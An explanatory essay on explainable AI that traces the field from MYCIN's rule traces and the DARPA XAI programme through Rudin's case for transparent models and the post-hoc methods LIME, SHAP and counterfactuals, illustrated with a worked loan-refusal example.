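# What counts as an explanation in explainable AI, and what qualitative studies in industry show about users' needs

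## How explanation became a research problem in AI, and what the main terms mean

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that builds and studies methods for explaining AI systems to people. Most of these systems are machine learning models, which extract patterns from past cases, such as repaid and unpaid loans, and apply them to new ones. Many of these models produce accurate outputs in ways that nobody can follow, including the engineers who trained them. Hospitals, banks and government agencies use them for decisions that someone may later have to defend. In the broadest sense, an explanation is any information that a person receives as an answer to how or why a system produced an output. Researchers have never agreed on what else an explanation has to be, and their disagreement goes back to AI systems that did not learn.

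### MYCIN and the limits of a rule trace

An early and unusually well documented case is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules drawn from experts. One rule was roughly this: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence (a weight of 0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. To reach a diagnosis, the program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules that could establish the goal, then for the facts those rules required, asking the physician questions along the way.

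The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the project's own retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the rule behind the program's current question, written in the programming language LISP. The researchers realised at their weekly meetings that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

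*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation that shows what WHY and HOW returned. MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY. MYCIN displayed the purpose of the question (to determine the category of the organism), three facts already established about the organism, and Rule 037, under which an infection caught outside hospital would be strong evidence, again 0.8, for the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moved one step up the chain, to Rule 003, which used the category to find the organism's identity. HOW moved down the chain. For the finding that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it returned Rule 027 and the weights the rule had contributed. For the gram stain, it returned "You said so" and the number of the question at which the physician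 had entered the result.

Both commands read from a record that the program kept as it ran, which listed each goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule succeeded or failed. The explanations could hardly be wrong about the calculation, because they were translated extracts from this record. Researchers now use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what the model did, and MYCIN's traces were very faithful in this sense.

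The retrospective lists five overlapping reasons for having an expert system explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Physicians were among the intended users, and a later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a clinical advice program. But the developers used the explanations too. Clancey (2019), who had worked on MYCIN as a doctoral student, told a panel of human-factors researchers that the team used the explanation system "every day" to refine its models of disease and diagnosis. Developers are also the main users of explanations in companies today.

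Scott and colleagues had written that printing the rules is enough if the rules adequately show why the program took an action. The rules did not meet this condition when the team tried to use them to teach medical students through a tutoring program named GUIDON. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, gives the example of a rule that a physician should not prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight. The reason is that the drug binds in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason, so it could show that it had applied the rule but not why the rule was a good one. It treated WHY as a request for the rule in which the current goal appeared and the goal that rule served, so a student who meant anything else still got that answer.

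The same gap affected the order of MYCIN's questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. The reason it asked one question before another was therefore often just the rule numbering, from which a student could learn nothing about diagnosis.

Supplying the missing reasons was harder than adding a line to each rule. Clancey argued that where an explanation should stop depends on its purpose and on what the listener already knows. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can continue through the chemistry of binding to the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they hear about the drug's effect on teeth. Clancey also noted that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) had already complained that MYCIN did not fit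 its explanations to the aims or characteristics of the person asking.

Swartout (1981), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached much the same diagnosis in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, using a different program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. In spring 1979 he had medical students and fellows run it and ask questions aloud. Some asked about method (how does the program calculate this target?), others about justification (why reduce the dose now?) and others about the meaning of a term on the screen. The program's explanation routines could handle the questions about method but not those about justification. The trials were informal, with Swartout answering the questions and no formal analysis afterwards, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of question comes up, but they do show that users asked for something the trace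 lacked. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, the trace showed that the program had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to various lists, but never plainly stated that the program was about to lower the dose.

Swartout compared a program to a cook who follows a recipe successfully without knowing why it contains baking powder. The program can run correctly without containing the knowledge its programmer used to write it. His XPLAIN system wrote the advisory program itself, starting from medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition makes it more dangerous. It also recorded each step by which it turned those principles into code, so a physician who asked why the program did something could get the medical reason as well as the program's step.

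### Learned models and the DARPA programme

This remedy works only if somebody had reasons for the model's calculations. Engineers have reasons for their choice of data and training procedure, but the procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a learned model until its outputs fit the past cases, and nobody has a reason for any particular number. A trace of the calculation still exists, but it may run to millions of multiplications. Such a model is usually called a black box, a term for any model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

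The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States military, began planning a programme on the problem in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Older systems could print their inference steps, but they were expensive to build and failed on the complexities of the real world. The learned models that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. Clancey objects to describing the older systems as failures. He argues that neural networks don't make models of causes and processes obsolete, just as statistics doesn't remove the need for causal theories in medicine.

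DARPA wanted end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Its recurring example was an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to follow up a computer's recommendation. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), written for bidders, specifies that the user is a domain expert, meaning someone skilled in the work the system serves, not in machine learning. It also says that explanations need not vary with the user's expertise, a surprising concession given what Wallis and Shortliffe had written about MYCIN.

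The call sketched three technical strategies:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features a person can recognise, or trains a second network to produce the explanations.
- Interpretable models replace the network with something more structured, such as a short list of rules.
- Model induction leaves the original model alone, observes which outputs it gives for which inputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way.

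All of them were based on the assumption that the most accurate models are usually the least explainable. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they describe as notional, so it shows an expected relationship rather than measurements. Some of the programme's later results ran counter to the assumption. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation, Turek, the programme's last manager, describes an image classifier that used explanation techniques to check its first guesses. Its accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft.

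Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), written for the twelfth team, reviews the literature of several disciplines on what makes an explanation good. Philosophers of science alone had treated explanation as logical deduction, an account of a mechanism, statistical inference, and something relative to the people involved and their purposes. DARPA had also hoped for a computational model of explanation that could predict which explanations would work, but the team produced only descriptive models.

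Testing took up much of the programme. The evaluation plan that Gunning and Aha describe compares people working under four conditions: with a system that explains its decisions, with the same system without explanations, with partial explanations, and with a standard system that cannot explain itself. It measures users' satisfaction, how accurately they understand the system, how well they perform the task, and whether their trust is appropriate. About 12,700 people took part, some 10,800 of them without a researcher guiding them. According to Turek, participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. He lists these as takeaways without effect sizes, so they are better read as the programme's account of its experience than as measured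 results. In 2016 the programme described a single type of user, the end user. By its end, Turek distinguishes developers, who use explanations to refine a system, from end users, who need help with a decision, and regulators, who want to know whether the system's decisions meet the rules.

### Lipton's analysis of "interpretability"

Two months before DARPA's call, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, examined what machine learning papers meant by calling a model interpretable. Many did not define the word. He reasoned that either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the second.

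Lipton found that researchers wanted interpretability for at least five purposes: to trust a model, to find causes, to judge whether it would work in new conditions, to get more information from it than its output alone, and to check that it treated people fairly. Accuracy on test data does not measure any of these. He gives the example of a model, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The prediction fit the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld from patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their risk.

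The methods meant to make models interpretable were just as varied. Lipton divides them into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain a model's output after the model has been built. Transparency can mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), that each input and each number has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or that the training procedure has known properties, such as always arriving at the same solution (algorithmic transparency).

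A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its training is well understood, but if it has thousands of inputs, nobody can keep the whole model in mind, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through. The individual weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. He therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature.

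People can explain their decisions, but nobody can inspect the workings of their brains, so humans count as interpretable in the post-hoc sense even though they are black boxes in terms of transparency. In a follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton argues that both supporters and critics of interpretable machine learning fail to settle on a specific definition.

### A loan refusal, and the terms applied to it

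An invented example can illustrate the terms. A lender's model uses two facts about an applicant to calculate a risk score, and the lender refuses applicants who score 50 or more. Real credit scoring is far more complex, with inputs that include late payments and the average age of accounts.

| Applicant has | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor high debt | 10 | Lend |
| Low income only | 20 | Lend |
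| High debt only | 30 | Lend |
| Low income and high debt | 60 | Refuse |

The applicant has a low income and high debt, scores 60, and is refused the loan. Low income alone adds 10 points to the starting score, and high debt alone adds 20. If the two effects added up, someone with both would score 40 and get the loan. The remaining 20 points come from the combination, and any explanation that divides the score between income and debt has to assign those points to one or both of them.

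For anyone who can see it, the table is a transparent model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. If the lender keeps the table secret, or if a large neural network produces the same four scores, the model is a black box to the applicant, who then depends on a post-hoc explanation. This might be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. For example, if the debt had not been high, the score would have been 20 and the lender would have agreed. The recipient of an explanation is the person it is given to. Here that could be the applicant, a loan officer (the domain expert), an engineer at the bank or a regulator, and there is no reason to expect one text to suit them all.

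Interpretability, broadly, is the degree to which a person can understand a model or its outputs, although some authors use the word only for models that need no added explanation. Published definitions differ on what this understanding consists of. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) quotes Tim Miller's definition, "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision", and reports another from Kim and colleagues, based on whether a person can consistently predict the model's decisions.

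The loan example shows how these definitions differ. Suppose the loan officer has never seen the table but has noticed over the years that the model turns down everyone with both problems and nobody else. She can predict its decisions perfectly, so she passes Kim's test. But she may not know that a score exists, let alone that the combination adds 20 points to it, so by Miller's definition she understands rather little. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, read literally, does not obviously rule out a letter telling the applicant that he "did not meet our criteria", since the letter is in understandable terms.

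Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and they propose three kinds of test to make up for the lack of one. In the most demanding, experts use explanations in their real work, and researchers check whether the work improves. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. The least demanding involves no people and scores a formal property, such as the number of inputs in a model, which is reasonable only if earlier studies with people have shown that the property matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish global interpretability, an understanding of the model's general patterns, from local interpretability, an understanding of the reasons for one decision. Their example of a local question is why a lender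 rejected a particular loan application.

DARPA's definition requires more than any of these. According to Gunning and Aha, it describes an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The lender's table is transparent but would not meet this definition, because it doesn't show for which applicants the score has been a poor guide to repayment. The definition also uses "explain" without defining it.

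Some authors give "interpretability" and "explainability" separate meanings to reduce confusion. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) ties explainability to a model's internal logic, so every explainable model is interpretable, but not every interpretable model is explainable. It then drops the distinction because so many of the studies it covers use the words interchangeably. *Explain To Decide* (2023) also reports this interchangeable use and cites Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, who distinguish interpretability, meaning that people can understand a description, from completeness, meaning that the description is accurate. Their distinction is more useful because a description can have either quality without the other. For example, "You were refused because of your debt" is easy to understand but omits other factors in the decision.

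These disagreements have produced five main views. Some researchers hold that only a transparent model counts as explained. Others think that an approximation can explain a black box if it is close enough. A more philosophical group treats explaining a model as a kind of scientific explanation, while Miller and those who follow him take an explanation to be an answer to a person's question. Lawyers tend to start from the decision and ask what the affected person is legally owed. The views differ on whom an explanation is for, whether it must match what the model did, and whether it must improve the decisions people make with it. Arguing about definitions cannot settle whether explanations improve decisions or what users want from them. Researchers have studied those questions through controlled experiments; semi-structured interviews, which have prepared topics but let the interviewer follow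 up freely; and field studies, in which an investigator watches people at work over weeks or months.

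## The view that only a transparent model is explained

On the strictest of the five views, a post-hoc explanation does not explain a black box at all, and anyone who has to answer for a serious decision needs a model that people can read. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She confines the argument to high-stakes decisions, such as bail, medical treatment and credit, and to finding faults in models. She calls a model "interpretable" only if it needs no added explanation because its designers restricted its form, for example to a few rules, or to a score that can only rise as debt rises. She thinks no single definition is possible because the useful restrictions depend on the field.

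### Rudin's dilemma

The usual way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs. If the simpler model agreed with the black box in every case, a court or lender could use it instead. If it agrees in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a person who receives a single explanation cannot tell whether that explanation is wrong. Rudin concludes that this person cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the black box either.

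In the loan example, "The model refuses people with low income and high debt" matches all four decisions, so a lender that needs only decisions could discard the model and keep the sentence. "The model refuses people with high debt" matches three of the four. It gives the right decision for the refused applicant, although it leaves out his income, but it wrongly predicts a refusal for somebody whose only problem is debt.

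An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Telling a defendant that he scored high because he is black may therefore be false, even if that explanation fits the scores. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

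Her other reasons are practical. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. A judge who cannot see the formula may not know that it leaves the charge's seriousness out. The score also requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error, and nobody can easily notice its effect on the score.

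### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. Rudin's main example predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. That is the complete model, and on data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of

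error rate + λ × number of rules.

The constant λ sets the penalty for each rule in the list. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them in advance.

A scoring system adds and subtracts whole points. One that Rudin reproduces has five items and predicts arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 adds a point, for instance, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9 per cent, while a 20-year-old with none scores 1, which corresponds to 50 per cent. Doctors have long written such systems by hand, but here an algorithm chooses the items and points.

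An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) presents one for home-equity loans. One input is an outside credit rating, where a higher rating means lower risk. Every applicant with a rating starts at −1.094 points. A rating below 81 adds 0.768, below 76 another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748, and below 64 another 0.782, so an applicant rated 33 gets 1.799 points. The model sorts its 23 inputs into ten groups, scores each group this way, converts each score into a probability of default, and combines the probabilities in a weighted sum.

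A purely additive model could not reproduce the lender's table, because it cannot represent the extra points for having both low income and high debt.

### Whether transparency costs accuracy

DARPA's notional graph showed the most accurate models as the least explainable. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, particularly for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a meaningful quantity. Chen and colleagues tested the claim on about 10,000 real applications from the credit-scoring company FICO. They trained each standard model twice, once on the original inputs and once on the same inputs divided into ranges, as with the credit rating above.

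| Model | Accuracy, original inputs (%) | Accuracy, inputs in ranges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (transparent) | – | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression (transparent) | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| XGBoost (hundreds of combined decision trees) | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4 | 73.1 |

The differences in the right-hand column are smaller than the variation between test samples, which was about two points. Preparing the inputs improved every model and made more difference than the choice of model. This fits Rudin's experience of predicting electrical failures in New York City, where algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. The FICO data are a favourable case for simple models, though. About half of the applicants defaulted and no model scored much above 74 per cent, so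 the data may have contained little more that a complex model could use.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate, readable models elsewhere. Many models usually fit a limited amount of data with nearly equal accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and conjectures that the larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Finding that model may still take considerable computing and expert time.

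Later evidence on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model from Microsoft Research, as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones. It also reports that boosted trees such as XGBoost generally beat deep networks on tables, but this supports Rudin less because hundreds of combined trees are also too complex to follow. *XNNTab* (2025), however, presents a neural network that beat standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested, equalled XGBoost on two and fell slightly short of it on three. Its designers consider the network interpretable too, so the result does not show that accuracy requires a black box, but it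 does suggest that logistic regression and decision trees are sometimes less accurate than more complex models.

The largest recent benchmark left out black boxes, so it cannot show whether transparent models perform as well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions such as loan default, it found no stable ranking and no reliable way to predict which method would do best on a new dataset. Methods that search for the smallest model also took much longer to train. A lender therefore has to try several transparent models on its own data to learn what it would give up by using one.

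Rudin's policy proposals would make lenders do this. The stronger one forbids a black box in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, and the weaker one only requires organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are. She expects commercial resistance, since a company can't charge much for three rules that anyone can copy. More recently, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (2026), repeats Rudin's dilemma, calls for much the same mandate, and blames its absence on the same commercial problem.

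### What the loan table explains

If Rudin is right, the lender should explain the refusal by giving the applicant the four-row table. He can find his row and see that either a higher income or less debt would have got him the loan. Nobody has to divide the points from the combination between income and debt.

The table does not show why the combination is so risky, or even that it is. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline had the same gap: physicians could read it without learning how the drug affects children's teeth. Rudin accepts this limit. She uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not of how the world works, and she notes that the inputs to a purely predictive model need not be causes. Her Rashomon argument raises another problem for the applicant. If many models are about equally accurate, another one might have approved him, and he cannot learn from the table why the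 lender chose this one.

### The reply from idealisation

Rudin's dilemma is weaker against explanations that are not complete substitute models. The statement "With less debt, you would have got the loan" is true of the lender's model, and the lender can check it by running the model again, but the statement could not replace the model. Rudin objects to counterfactual explanations for a different reason, which is that the lender does not know which changes are easier for the applicant. He might get the loan by cutting his debt by $5,000 and raising his savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 a week more. This is a good reason to doubt that one counterfactual is enough, but it doesn't make the counterfactual false.

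Some philosophers go further and defend explanations that are partly false. Scientists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which describes molecules as taking up almost no space and never attracting one another. No real molecules are like this, but the law still predicts pressure well under many conditions, and it is easier to understand because it omits forces that make little difference there. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. These defenders argue that a method such as LIME, which imitates a black box near one case with a simple weighted sum, idealises the black box in the same way.

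*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) adds that a transparent model is itself a simplification of the world. If people accept an imperfect match between model and world, Oh sees no principled reason to reject one between explanation and model. He asks only for "bounded factivity", meaning truth within stated and tested limits.

The parallel is weaker for decisions about individuals. When the lender's table gives the wrong result for an applicant, it still shows correctly how the lender reached the decision, whereas a mistaken post-hoc explanation misinforms the applicant about how it was reached. Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, but people who receive an explanation seldom know when it does. Oh acknowledges that he has not made his limits measurable.

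His one case study is about research, where the risks are different. Klein and colleagues applied post-hoc methods to a model trained on images of pancreatic tissue. The results suggested that in type 2 diabetes the hormone-producing cell clusters lie closer to fat cells. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed the association statistically. A wrong explanation would have led only to a failed test, whereas for a loan applicant the explanation is usually the last step in the process.

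Authors sympathetic to the reply have since limited it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that explanations can be idealisations but finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods do not qualify as good idealisations. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, adopt Fleisher's description of a post-hoc explanation as a model of a model. They argue that such an explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world but cannot establish them alone, even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes the model perfectly.

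### Models with too many rules

A model can be transparent in form and still be too large for anyone to understand. Someone could understand each of 5,000 rules without knowing what they do together, and Lipton made a similar argument about linear models with thousands of inputs. Rudin largely agrees, and treats small size as a useful measure of interpretability for tabular data because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

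For larger models, she points out that one rule may be enough to explain a single decision. Her example is a lender that refuses anyone who meets any one of what may be hundreds of conditions, such as having both a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments. The lender can show a refused applicant the condition they met. Unlike a post-hoc approximation, that condition is certain to be a correct and sufficient reason for the refusal.

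The applicant could, however, meet ten other conditions for denial, and then fixing the one on her letter would not get her approved. An approval can't be explained by a single condition, since it depends on every condition being false, and Rudin assumes that lenders need not justify approvals. A regulator who wants to know whether the conditions are unfair as a group still has to study all of them. How transparent such a model is therefore depends on who is reading it and what they want to know. The benchmarks do not measure this. Billa and colleagues use a model's size as a stand-in for interpretability because they have no consistent way to compare different kinds of models.

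### Language models that are interpretable by design

Rudin concedes that deep learning has large advantages on images, and that keeping a model small does little to make it understandable when the inputs are pixels. She proposes instead a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The comparisons determine the answer, so they are not post-hoc explanations, and these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. But only the last stage makes these comparisons, and the layers before it are still those of an ordinary neural network.

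The company Guide Labs has made a similar compromise for text. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Just before the model produces a word, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts: about 33,000 concepts with human labels, about 100,000 that it found for itself during training, and a remainder. The score of each possible next word is then exactly

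sum of the concepts' contributions + contribution of the remainder.

Steerling's users can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can weaken one to change the output without retraining the model. Replacing a word of the prompt with a blank also measures how much that word mattered. This may give meaningless results with an ordinary model, which was never trained on blanks, but Steerling was trained to fill them in.

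Over 84 per cent of the contribution to the model's outputs comes through the concepts, and removing the rest has only a small effect on several benchmarks. That share includes concepts that the model learned without human labels. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports an average score of 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B, which used about twice the training computation, and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, which used about four times as much. A comparison of models trained with and without the concept layer is more informative. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow across a thousandfold range of computation. This is good evidence against the assumption that interpretability reduces performance more as language models improve, although the largest commercial models lie well outside that range.

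*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, states that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". A user may learn that the concept "state elections" contributed to a word, but not how the billions of earlier calculations activated that concept. The concept's label may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, so its contribution is numerically correct but its name is misleading. The February announcement described the model as tracing an output to the training data that "drove" it, but the technical report claims only to find training passages that the model represents as similar.

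## The view that a black box can be explained by approximating it

Researchers who hold this view leave the black box unchanged and explain its outputs one at a time. They accept the starting point of Rudin's dilemma, that a simple description cannot match a complex model everywhere. But they think a description can be accurate enough around a single case, which is what a refused loan applicant asks about. Most of their work uses LIME, Shapley values or counterfactual explanations. Counterfactuals are exact statements about the model rather than approximations, but a lender can also produce them without examining the model's internals.

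### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain the output of a model f for a case x, LIME looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

The first term measures how badly g imitates f near x. The second is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that g uses. When g is a weighted sum, the first term is

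L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where each z is an altered copy of the case. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and case grows, and the constant σ sets how quickly it shrinks.

To explain why a classifier assigned a text to a certain topic, LIME deletes words from the text at random, runs the classifier on what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. It then selects a few words and fits a weight to each, and this short list of weighted words is the explanation.

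The lender's model has only two yes-or-no inputs, so the copies can only be the four rows of the table. If all four rows count equally, the best fit is

score ≈ 5 + 20 for low income + 30 for high debt.

This gives the refused applicant 55 points instead of 60. It is wrong by five points in every row, yet it gets all four decisions right. If a copy loses half its weight for each problem it lacks, the applicant's own row counts most, and the two numbers rise to 23.3 and 33.3. Only σ has changed, while the lender's model is the same. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to chance in the sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in the fitting and warns users not to overlook them.

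### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The inputs are the members and the model's output is the winnings. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The formula gives the average change in the expected output when i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time.

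Two inputs can be added in two orders. Suppose the lender's baseline is an applicant with neither problem, who scores 10. If low income comes first, it adds 10 points and high debt then adds 40. If high debt comes first, it adds 20 and low income then adds 30. Income's share is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20, and debt's is the average of 40 and 20, which is 30. The shares add up to the full rise from 10 to 60. The rule splits the 20 points that arise only when both problems are present equally between them.

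SHAP normally measures from an average over the data instead of from one chosen applicant. Suppose half of all applicants have a low income, half have high debt, and the two are independent. The average score is 30 overall, 40 among people with a low income, and 45 among people with high debt. Low income adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 12.5. High debt adds 15 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 17.5.

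The ranking of the two can also change. If only a tenth of applicants have a low income while half have high debt, income's share is 22.5 and debt's is 15.5, because this applicant's low income is now more unusual than the high debt.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties:

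- *Local accuracy*: the numbers add up to the model's actual output. LIME's total of 55 fails this.
- *Missingness*: an input that is absent from the case gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, its share does not fall.

The theorem determines how to divide the points only once somebody has chosen a baseline to measure from. Exact calculation is also slow, because the number of sets doubles with each added input, but Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure, with a particular choice of weights, estimates the same values.

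### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose that organisations give people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. Every input that an explanation does not mention stays the same. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, so it describes the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different.

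The refused applicant has two counterfactuals, one about his debt and one about his income. Without the low income, he would score 30 and get the loan. Which is closer to his actual situation depends on how one compares a change in income with a change in debt, and Wachter and colleagues do not recommend any one measure of distance. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by how easily the person could change each input. This partly answers Rudin's objection that a lender does not know which change is easiest, since the applicant can choose for himself.

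The methods have now produced quite a collection of explanations for one refusal:

| Explanation | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all rows count equally | 20 | 30 |
| LIME, nearer rows count more | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Shapley values, measured from an applicant with neither problem | 20 | 30 |
| Shapley values, each problem affects half the population | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Shapley values, low income affects a tenth and high debt half | 22.5 | 15.5 |
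| Counterfactuals | Removing it reverses the refusal | Removing it reverses the refusal |

These explanations are all correct, but they differ because each compares the applicant with a different person or thing. One decision can therefore have several correct explanations, some of which differ on which problem mattered more.

A reader can draw a false conclusion from a correct number. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, treat an explanation as evidence from the model together with the meaning a person gives it. For example, "Debt contributed 17.5 points" is accurate evidence, but an applicant may well take it to mean that paying off the debt would lower his score by 17.5 points, when it would lower it by 40.

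### What the methods offer

LIME, the general version of SHAP and counterfactuals need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model, including types not yet invented. A bank can use them to compare a neural network with a set of decision trees in the same terms. They also take fairly little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 combined decision trees on a laptop in under three seconds, although explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes. Checking a counterfactual takes one run of the model.

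An approximate explanation can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. An engineer could confirm this explanation by counting words in the data, but a loan applicant could not check an explanation that way.

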